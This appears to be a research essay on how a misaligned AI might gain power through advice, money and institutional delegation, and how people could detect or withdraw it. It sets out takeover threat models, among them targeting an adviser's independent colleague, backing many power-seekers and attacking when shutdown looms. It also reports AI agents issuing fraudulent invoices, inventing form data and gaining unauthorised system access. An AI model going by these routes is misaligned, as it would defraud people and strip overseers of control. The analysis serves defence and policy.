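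The same research is less reassuring about trusted advisers, because two of the strongest effects in it are obedience to authority and conformity. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, about two thirds of people kept giving what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when a scientist told them to. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people judged which of several lines matched another in length after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the time they gave that answer too, although the right one was obvious. An AI adviser with a superb record would have authority, and if everyone in the office used it, it would also seem to have unanimous support.

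These experiments also suggest a simple defence. When one of Asch's actors gave the right answer, conformity dropped to between 5% and 10%. When two actors posing as participants in Milgram's experiment refused to go on, only a tenth of the real participants continued to the end. A minister might be much safer if a single person in the room formed a view without using the AI and stated it aloud. This would work only if she kept that person around, so an AI trying to mislead her would have good reason to target the official in the earlier example first.

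Short videos and games that demonstrate common manipulation tricks also make people better at spotting misinformation, but the benefit tends to fade within weeks without a reminder. Officials could take a refresher course every month. But these lessons cover tricks in what people are shown, and the main danger with a trusted AI adviser is that it could leave out important information.

Many sceptics worry more about dependence than about any single act of persuasion. People who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier and to rely on them more, though it isn't clear how much the chatbots cause this and how much lonely people seek them out. Both these sceptics and the people who fear AI's influence as a trusted adviser are concerned about relationships that last for months or years, which none of the experiments above studied.

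### A trial with planted errors

A long trial could settle much of this. Researchers would give decision-makers an AI adviser for a year, plant a few errors in its advice and privately record each one. The decision-makers might be civil servants, judges or company directors, working on realistic practice cases so that bad decisions harmed no one. They would consent at the start to receiving advice that might sometimes be wrong, without being told which advice or how often.

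The planted errors would have to be rare, because an adviser that was obviously wrong every week would never earn the trust that the trial is meant to study. If each of 200 people received 500 recommendations over the year, 10 of them bad, there would be 2,000 errors to analyse, but each person would meet fewer than one a month. Some errors should be false facts, which a careful reader could check. Others should be missing options or weak versions of the opposing case, because the argument about trusted advisers depends mostly on these.

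Other groups would get the same advice, errors included. One would believe the advice came from a human expert, to test the comparison with human advisers. Another would include a colleague who wasn't allowed to use the AI, to test whether one independent person protects an office as well as one protected Asch's participants. The researchers would also have to count how often people rejected good advice, because someone who ignored the AI completely would avoid every planted error but lose all the AI's benefits.

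The most important result would be how the share of planted errors that people acted on changed over time. If it rose from 20% in the first month to 60% in the twelfth, even with colleagues there to object, an AI could probably gain a great deal of power just by giving good advice and waiting. If it stayed near 20%, or fell as people learned the adviser's weaknesses, ministers could probably handle a misaligned AI adviser of that ability much as they handle a biased general.

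## How far AI can gain control of money and businesses

An AI that people trust could gain power through their money as well as their decisions. It might own wealth, if the law treated a bank account or a factory as its property. It might direct wealth that belongs to others, as a fund manager does with pensions. Or it might become so useful that a business's owners couldn't run the business without it, even though they had the right to remove it.

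A fund manager can direct billions while owning very little, and so could an AI. In AI 2027, for instance, the AI that plans the economic zones doesn't need to own any part of them.

### What an AI can own

Only legal persons, such as humans and companies, can own property, and AI systems generally aren't legal persons. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, pointed out in a 2025 discussion paper that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them (Legal Cheek, 2025). According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission wasn't sure that any AI was advanced enough to deserve this status, but it expected the idea to get more attention if the technology kept improving.

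In the United States, Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with laws or bills of this kind. A bill in Ohio would also bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

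An AI could get around a ban on ownership by running a company, since a company can own things. John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents this, even with no human in charge. Setting it up has since become easy. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes a service from the financial firm Meow that lets a user's AI agent form a company and open a bank account for it in one conversation. Each agent can have its own company, account and card. According to The Paypers, the agent can't move money on its own by default, but a busy owner might well want to change that.

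Delaware, the legal home of more than 2 million companies, may create a new kind of company with an AI as its manager. Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, describe it in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026). The draft bill, Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), gives each company a single owner, who must be a human or an ordinary Delaware company. The AI runs the business and must record everything it does. The owner must supply enough capital and can dissolve the company at any time, but usually isn't liable for its debts.

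Delaware's planned 30-month trial of AI-run companies would exclude banking and bar one such company from owning another. An ordinary company could own one, though, and an AI might be making that company's decisions too. The trial was still only a proposal on 19 November, when Quinn (2026) wrote about it in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to take it up next year.

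The law mostly stops an AI from owning wealth in its own name, but does little to limit how much wealth it directs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might effectively come to own themselves.

### How well AI runs a business

For now, the bigger obstacle is that AI is bad at making money. In the latest test, Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had three leading models start five real businesses each. Every business got $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email, and ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026 without human help. The models had to offer something customers couldn't get from a chatbot, deliver it within 24 hours and avoid contacting strangers to sell it (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*).

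| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned customers away. Claude did make sales, mainly of same-day funeral programmes and energy reports that builders need for permits, but it spent more on advertising than it earned.

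Claude's five businesses lost $1,013 between them, but they would have come close to breaking even if they had turned as many clicks into sales as a typical business run by humans. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for the typical business. At 4%, Claude's revenue would have been about $1,640 and its loss about $70, assuming that the extra orders were of similar value and cost nothing to fulfil. These results leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish. The test also lasted only three days, and plenty of human businesses make nothing in their first three days.

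Andon Labs' longer tests have gone badly too. Since April, an AI called Mona has run a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000 and human baristas. Mona arranged the electricity, hired staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, probably because it forgot what it had already ordered. After about a month, the café had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 of food and drink (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). In November, it still made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days Mona's computing costs alone matched or exceeded the café's revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

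A San Francisco shop run by an AI manager called Luna had a larger budget of $100,000, but it had taken in only $2,000 when the Retail Owners Institute wrote about it. One of Andon Labs' founders thought Luna could do each task separately but lacked some strategic ability needed to run a profitable shop. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna dismissed a worker in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, having forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

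People can also talk an AI out of its money. When Andon Labs and Anthropic put an AI in charge of a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded it to give away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). People would try much harder to persuade an AI that had gathered a fortune to give it up.

AI agents have made some progress in running businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help. Later, in the second phase of a project that had Claude run small shops in Anthropic's offices, Anthropic largely eliminated the weeks in which the shops lost money. But curious colleagues are unusually friendly customers. These results suggest that an AI couldn't yet get rich through honest business on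 its own, but they don't justify much confidence about the next few years.

### Spending other people's money

An AI can direct wealth that somebody else has already earned, so it doesn't need to be good at making money itself. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to let AI choose their staff, suppliers and investments, and consumers to follow its recommendations about what to buy. They add that employers must pay the minimum wage and social security contributions for human workers, while hardly any comparable rules raise the cost of using AI.

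Financial firms are preparing for this. Mastercard, Visa, Stripe, PayPal and Google have announced ways for agents to pay for things, according to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee behind the new kind of company, said in June that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving agents access to share-trading platforms. This shows that a large bank is willing to let agents try trading, though not that they trade well.

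Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse could extend this to households. The amount agents spend without anyone approving the particular purchase would be a better measure of how much money they direct than the number of people who sign up. Someone who tells an agent to keep the fridge full has handed over many decisions that a user who approves every purchase still makes, at least formally.

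Even a person's approval may not mean much if the agent chose the options. In the experiment with sponsored books, people made the final choice themselves. An AI gains very little power from one household's shopping, but if the agents of ten million households all ran on the same model, their combined purchases could determine whether a supermarket succeeds or fails.

### How long it would take to own half of everything

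Suppose that AI systems somehow own one millionth of the world's wealth, keep everything they earn and reinvest it. Suppose also that their wealth grows continuously at a rate that is higher than everyone else's by *g* per year. After *t* years, the ratio of AI wealth to all other wealth is:

ratio = 0.000001 × e^(*g* × *t*)

AI owns half of everything when this ratio reaches 1, which happens when:

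*t* = ln(1,000,000) ÷ *g* = 13.8 ÷ *g*

| Growth gap (*g*) | Change in the ratio | Years until AI owns half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Grows 5% a year | 276 |
| 0.5 | Grows 65% a year | 28 |
| 0.69 | Doubles every year | 20 |
| 2.77 | Doubles every quarter | 5 |

A human investor who beat everyone else by 5 percentage points a year for decades would be famous. At that rate, an AI would need almost three centuries to increase its wealth about a millionfold relative to everyone else's. To do so within five years, it would have to double its relative wealth every quarter.

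AI has grown money that fast only in simulation. The Decoder describes a test in which models ran an imaginary start-up for 500 days, beginning with $1 million. Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $47.15 million, so its money doubled about every 90 days. But 11 of the 14 models never finished a run with more than $1 million, and the simulated market followed fixed rules.

The calculation also makes assumptions that favor the AI. It starts the AI with one millionth of the world's wealth, which is $500 million if the total is $500 trillion (a round number for illustration). An AI that started with $1,000, as the models did in Andon Labs' test, would need about 39 doublings instead of 20. Growth would also probably slow down as the AI got richer. A small fund can double its money by finding one bargain, but a fund with a tenth of the world's wealth would need to find an enormous number.

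Regulators should worry, however, that an AI whose relative wealth doubled every year would look like any other successful investor for the first ten years. It would own only about 0.1% of everything by then, but half after another ten years.

AI could come to manage much of the world's wealth without ever earning higher returns than human managers. If owners gave AI another 5% of the world's wealth to manage each year, it would manage half of it after ten years. The shift could also happen faster, since a thousand firms can sign up for the same service in one month. This would give a misaligned AI decisive power only if the same AI, or several that cooperated, managed most of the money. The owners could also take their money back if they could still cope without the AI.

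### Four possible countermeasures

Governments and companies could try to fill important economic roles with trustworthy AI before a misaligned AI could take them. If trustworthy AI already runs warehouses and manages pension funds, a misaligned AI has fewer legal ways to earn money or make itself indispensable. Competition will put AI into many of these roles even without a government programme, but that AI won't necessarily be trustworthy, because firms can compare AIs' prices and results much more easily than their goals. If they choose wrongly, they will give a misaligned AI the economic power this measure was meant to deny it.

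Scruples may also put an AI at a disadvantage. In Andon Labs' test, Claude refused to enter a false birth date on a form, while Gemini twice made one up. Gemini also finished tasks that the other models passed to a human. It still lost the most money, so the test doesn't show that dishonesty is profitable. But a firm that wanted an agent to work without interruptions might have preferred Gemini.

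Banks already have to establish who their customers are, and these identity checks would make it harder for an AI to bank without human allies. The checks can confirm that a real person is behind a company, but not that this person makes its decisions. An AI with one willing or deceived human partner, like those in Karnofsky's scenario, could therefore pass. With Meow's service, the agent itself goes through the identity checks as part of the application, according to the Miami Herald.

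Stricter rules could require companies to register any AI that runs them. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) recommends registration, decisions that people can read, and human control. Delaware's draft would also require its AI-run companies to identify themselves as such in their names. These rules would help regulators see how much money a particular model directs, but an AI trying to hide would use an ordinary company and not disclose its role.

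Limits on AI ownership are weaker than they sound. A ban like Ohio's would stop an AI from holding property in its own name, which AI systems generally can't do anyway. A cap on the wealth of each AI-run company would be easy to avoid. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises an argument by Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, that such companies cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split one business into many with very little capital each. Zucca is concerned with who pays for accidents, but splitting a business would also keep each company under a wealth cap. Regulators would have to add up the wealth of all the companies that one model runs.

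Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez think that banning AI-run companies would drive them offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They would rather have such companies in Delaware, where officials can suspend them. Jenkins (2026), writing for corporate lawyers, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, from liability. A registered company is easier to shut down than a secret one, but an owner who has to pay for an AI's mistakes has more reason to watch it. The draft bill still leaves owners liable if they use the company for fraud or underfund it.

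Competition law is more promising because it could also restrict how much wealth an AI directs. But authorities usually look for mergers, agreements between rivals, and single companies that dominate a market. A thousand firms that all let one AI set their prices and choose their suppliers haven't merged, and they may have no agreement with each other. An authority could instead treat the company that supplies the AI as the dominant one and, for example, stop it from serving more than a third of the firms in an industry.

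Each industry would then have at least three suppliers, which would make it easier to replace one of them. This would help less if the suppliers' AIs colluded or shared the same faults. The authority would also have to act early, because competition cases often take years, and by then the firms might depend on the AI too heavily to accept a change.

### Illegal income and small sums

These measures deal mainly with lawful business, but an AI could also steal. Having trustworthy AIs fill economic roles first wouldn't prevent theft, and an AI that steals wouldn't register. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam.

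Neither scheme earned anything, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. But after email providers blocked its messages, Qwen turned to fraud without anyone suggesting it. A more capable AI might break into bank accounts or demand ransoms. Secure software would make those attacks harder, but it would do much less to stop somebody from paying an invoice by mistake.

A takeover might also need very little money. An AI that relied on persuasion might only have to rent some servers, pay a few people who didn't know who they were working for, and fund a friendly campaign group. Suppose it needed $10 million. That wouldn't buy a government, but it might be enough if the government already followed the AI's advice. Starting from $1,000, the AI would reach $10 million in about 13 doublings, or a little over three years if its money doubled every quarter. Ten million dollars is 0.000002%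 of the $500 trillion in the illustration, far too little for a competition authority to notice.

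## Whether institutions would give up control and could take it back

An AI could do a lot with ten million dollars only if it already held much of an institution's authority. Few institutions would give up that much authority in a single decision. But a benefits office might start by letting an AI write its letters, and find ten years later that none of its staff could decide a claim without it.

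### Four steps of delegation

In an office like this, the AI would probably start by drafting, then recommend, then decide unless somebody overruled it, and finally decide alone.

| What the AI does | What staff still do | What withdrawal would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts letters | Decide every claim | Letters take longer |
| Recommends decisions | Read every claim and agree or disagree | Decisions take longer |
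| Decides unless overruled | Handle objections and check a few claims | A backlog, because too few staff remain |
| Decides alone | Nothing routine | The service stops until the office hires and trains people |

Withdrawing the AI becomes hard once its decisions take effect unless someone overrules them, because the office can then save money by cutting staff. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the office receives 1,000 claims a day and has 100 caseworkers, who decide 10 each. While the AI only recommends, somebody still has to read every claim. Once its decisions take effect, 20 caseworkers might be enough to handle the objections. If the office then switched the AI off, those 20 could decide 200 claims a day, and the backlog would grow by 800 a day, reaching 16,000 after 20 working days. The office could hire more people, but the staff left to train them might not have decided an ordinary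 claim for years.

An institution could lose control to an AI without any change in the law. The minister responsible would keep the right to overrule any of the AI's decisions, but she would have to find the bad ones first, and the AI would have written the files she searched. She could keep her formal authority for years after losing real control. Counting how often she overrules the AI wouldn't show whether she still has control, since a low number could mean that its decisions are excellent or that nobody reads them.

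An office can also hand decisions to an AI by accident. If caseworkers must approve every recommendation the AI makes but spend only five seconds on each, the AI in effect decides unless they overrule it.

### How far delegation has gone

In military targeting, outsiders can find it hard to tell these steps apart. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but many officers work at once, so each may have had much longer per target.

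Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A parliament would struggle to find out how much an AI contributed to a decision if even the AI developer's chief executive doesn't know.

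Delegation in civilian government is harder to measure, but AI companies publish figures on their own delegation. According to The Decoder, Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, so the company has already delegated most of the drafting.

Some judgement about research is also passing to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

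People still supervised that work, so the AI's role was somewhere between recommending decisions and making them unless a person overruled it. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is less solid than it looks, but even half that figure would be a big change for six months. AI doing this share of the research also matters more than AI doing the same share of a benefits office's work, because the research produces the next AI. The Decoder reports Anthropic's warning that if AI did all of the research, rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less understood until people lost control.

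Ordinary users also delegate. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half of which involved people handing over consequential tasks. This is weaker evidence about giving up control, since a user who dislikes the result can usually ignore it.

### Withdrawals that have worked

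A government can still get a leading AI withdrawn, even if it prefers light regulation and has no law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The same administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

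This was an easy case, however. The models didn't resist, and the company obeyed. The models had been in use only briefly, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around them, and those who had could go back to older models. A ministry that withdrew every AI after ten years of use would have only its own staff to fall back on. Officials would also find it harder to order a withdrawal if they got their advice from the AI they were withdrawing.

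Companies have also paused or slowed work on their own models. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after finding that it had made significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. Less than two weeks later, according to X-Risk Daily, OpenAI announced a wider slowdown because an AI agent under test had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that Anthropic also reported slowing some of its training to improve safety.

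These decisions delayed the companies, but no one who depended on the models lost anything. The pause on Astra was also temporary, and by the end of November one version was running businesses in Andon Labs' test.

A company could promise in advance to stop, but it can easily weaken that promise. In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's latest safety policy had dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts Amodei's reply that the company needed the flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable when nobody knows what the next model will be like, but it means the company will decide whether to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

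### Whether anyone would notice in time

People don't withdraw an AI they still trust, so taking back control depends on them noticing that something is wrong. The best evidence on whether they would notice comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested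 to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Its veto power makes their criticism more credible, because it would normally push reviewers towards politeness.

If the main protection is that AI systems have weak capabilities, it will not last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

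Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, but people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models already had. Anthropic had publicly written that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version acknowledged the factor might exceed 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. A warning that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2 is easy to dispute, especially for people who want to continue the work.

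Companies can also be slow to discover what their AI models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as bad.

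The company took about seven months to notice something that had left a complete written record, and it noticed partly because an outsider was about to look. Misleading advice to a minister would probably be even harder to spot.

METR had tested monitoring earlier in the year in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Monitors caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios, according to a summary of the pilot, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). If the rate were 80% in real life and each attempt were independent, an AI that needed to act once would have a 20% chance of going unnoticed, and one that needed to act ten times would almost certainly be caught.

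This is not very reassuring, because the pilot left out indirect ways of undermining human control, such as gradually gaining influence over the people in charge. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods even for measuring whether AI might try to undermine control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the existing tests.

### Whether society would push back

Other people might stop an AI that official watchdogs missed. An online essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, recounts a debate in which one side argued that power has "mostly an efficient market", where anyone who gathers a lot of it attracts rivals who want it for themselves. Unlike software under attack, people also adapt to new tricks and become suspicious when strange things keep happening.

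The essay replies that Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler took over countries anyway. An AI could pick an ambitious person and help them do the same, or back several people at once and put more effort into whoever made progress. It could also wait. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his chance, and unemployment caused by AI might produce a similar crisis.

These cases show that pushback can fail, but they don't show how often, because history remembers the few who succeeded. The essay admits that most people with such ambitions fail. It answers that this is a reason to back many of them, and the arithmetic partly supports it. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an AI backs 50 people, each with an independent 2% chance of gaining power. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

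1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

But every extra person is also somebody who might expose the AI. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Backing many people therefore works well only if exposure is very unlikely or nobody acts on it. Exposure might be unlikely, because a politician who thinks of the AI as a good speechwriter doesn't know there is anything to expose.

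A commenter on the essay suggested that if everyone had persuasive AI, more people would compete for power, which might spread it more evenly. This seems right if the AIs are independent. But if rival politicians all use the same AI, it doesn't much matter which of them wins.

Jedlička argues, against Kulveit and colleagues, that people would fight back, and he cites historical cases. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the Luddites did. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

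He also expects people to react to what they think is coming, much as customers can ruin a healthy bank because they believe it will fail. This is his best point, because such a reaction could come early, while pulling back from AI is still easy. Countries would also react differently. The European Union might keep human staff longer than the United States because it protects workers more strongly, and others could then see whether its offices coped better when an AI failed.

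Yet he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects AI to create defenders with money and political influence, such as employees of AI companies and of firms that depend on them. In the benefits office, claimants who get an answer in a minute might defend AI too.

People also need a specific target to push back against. They can protest against a dictator, a redundancy plan or a data centre, but few would protest because an AI drafts letters slightly better than it did last year. Society therefore seems more likely to stop an AI that visibly grabs power than one that gains it through thousands of ordinary decisions, unless institutions have ways of making those decisions visible.

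### Safeguards that would keep withdrawal possible

An office with several AI suppliers can drop one without stopping work. If three suppliers each handle a third of the claims and the office drops one, the other two must each take on 50% more. An AI company can do that by renting more computers, which is much faster than training caseworkers. But the office needs records and instructions that any supplier's AI can use. Jedlička mentions that American railways had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and an office whose files suit only one AI has a similar problem. Having several suppliers also does little about faults that all the models share, and the office would still depend on AI in general.

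Separating duties means that whoever supplies the AI doesn't also check it or decide whether to switch it off. AI companies are moving in this direction, though unevenly. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto the risk analysis they publish (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR accepts no payment for its work, according to Chan and Huamani, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which a company could withdraw.

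AI is also taking over some of the checking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment of its own models, and in the transcript search Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. People couldn't read that many, so using AI may be unavoidable. But the checking is separate from the work being checked only if people check a sample themselves or use another company's AI.

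People should probably keep making some decisions without consulting the AI, such as how much authority it gets, who audits it and who may switch it off. The office could also have staff decide a random 5% of ordinary claims without the AI, which would be 50 claims a day, or full-time work for five caseworkers. Five people couldn't run the office, but they could train others, and the minister could compare their decisions with the AI's. The comparison would reveal a general bias in the AI much more easily than it would reveal a few deliberate errors.

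Rehearsing withdrawal of the AI is the most direct test, because it measures whether people can manage without the AI instead of asking them. Its one serious limit is that it can't show whether the AI would resist a real withdrawal, since a misaligned AI that recognised the drill would have strong reason to cooperate. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

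A rehearsal also achieves little if failing it has no consequences. The minister could decide beforehand that if the office can't keep up for a week, it must hire caseworkers before giving the AI any more authority. With only 20 caseworkers left, a five-day drill would leave 4,000 claims waiting. The backlog would annoy her and the claimants, but she would discover the staff shortage while she could still fix it.

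## Whether a takeover without attack depends on force in the end

Unlike a drill, a real attempt to withdraw an AI's power might make a misaligned AI fight back. The best reply to the critics of resilience rests on this possibility. An AI that has gained power through trust and money keeps it only while people let it, because a minister can change her mind and a court can freeze an account. If the AI couldn't defeat those people, they could still reverse its gains, so it hasn't taken over. On this view, every takeover depends on force in the end, so defences against force matter.

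The reply is partly right. An AI could also keep power by making sure nobody wants to take it back, or by making people so dependent that they don't dare. But persuasion would have to keep working on everyone who could order the AI's power withdrawn, including future officeholders. Dependence protects the AI only while people think stopping it would be worse than living with it. An AI that could win a fight could keep power even if persuasion and dependence both failed.

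An AI taking over might never have to fight, or even seize weapons. In AI 2027, two years after Agent-5 puts off its coup, the AIs have robots and weapons that the American and Chinese governments approved. Defenses such as air filters and secure software wouldn't have stopped either government from approving them.

### When an AI would attack

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect a worse result from attacking than from not attacking. Buterin expects "a high probability of an attack even partially failing" to deter an AI that is already powerful, presumably because it has a lot to lose.

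A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates when he would be right. Let *V* be the value the AI puts on winning, *L* its loss if an attack fails, *S* the value of its present position, and *p* the attack's chance of success. The AI attacks if it expects more from attacking than from staying peaceful:

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*

Rearranged, this becomes:

*p* > (*S* + *L*) ÷ (*V* + *L*)

The table shows the chance of success the AI would need if winning is worth 100.

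| Value of present position (*S*) | Nothing to lose (*L* = 0) | *L* = 50 | *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any chance | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

With *L* at 50, an AI that gets little from peace would attack if its chances were about even, but one that already gets most of what it wants would need to be 87% sure of winning. This supports Buterin, but it also means that his defences may do least against the AI that has gained the most influence. If air filters and other defences cut an attack's chance of success from 60% to 40%, they would deter an AI with a position worth 20, but an AI with a position worth 80 wouldn't have attacked even at 60%.

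*S* also includes whatever the AI expects to gain by waiting. An AI whose influence grows every year might put *S* close to *V*, even if it wants all the resources of space. It would be very easy to deter from attacking, because it would expect to win without an attack.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have led them to act as if nuclear deterrence will work forever. A peace that rests on defences against AI could easily mislead people in the same way. Even if deterrence had only a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be 63%.

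The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a similar model, which researchers use to study wars between countries. Two sides dispute some resources, and the winner of a war gets everything the war doesn't destroy. A side with a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the resources can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of them by fighting, so it would attack only if it already had less than that. Because war destroys some of the resources, both sides would always prefer some division of them to fighting.

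Wars still happen, often because the two sides disagree about who would win. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two have never fought. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many of them can't imagine AI as anything but obedient. An AI could be overconfident too, and whether it is deterred depends on its own estimate of *p*. A country that wanted its defences to deter an attack would therefore have to let potential attackers find out how good those defences were.

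### When deterrence fails

Deterrence is weakest against an AI that is much stronger than its opponents. With a 99% chance of success, an attack in the model above is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 50 = 98.5, so even an AI with a position worth 80 would attack. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, points out that an AI this strong can ignore the downsides of failure, so it has reason to take over if it prefers ruling the world to its best peaceful option. It might object to some methods, such as killing, but it would have so many routes that it could probably find an acceptable one.

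Carlsmith thinks one AI could get that far ahead, especially if capabilities rise very fast, but he doesn't take it for granted. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and people could use them to guard against the strongest. Goldstein leaves vastly stronger AIs out of his analysis because they wouldn't bargain with people, just as people don't bargain with ants. Deterrence therefore works mostly against AIs that people could still hurt.

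An AI that expects it might be shut down also has more reason to attack. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an AI that gets one unit of reward per period and values each period's reward 1% less than the one before. With no risk of shutdown, its future would be worth 100 units. A 1% risk per period cuts this to about 50. Taking over would remove the risk but lose one period's reward, leaving a future worth 99 units. The AI would therefore gain from a takeover as long as it lost no more than about 49 further units in the process.

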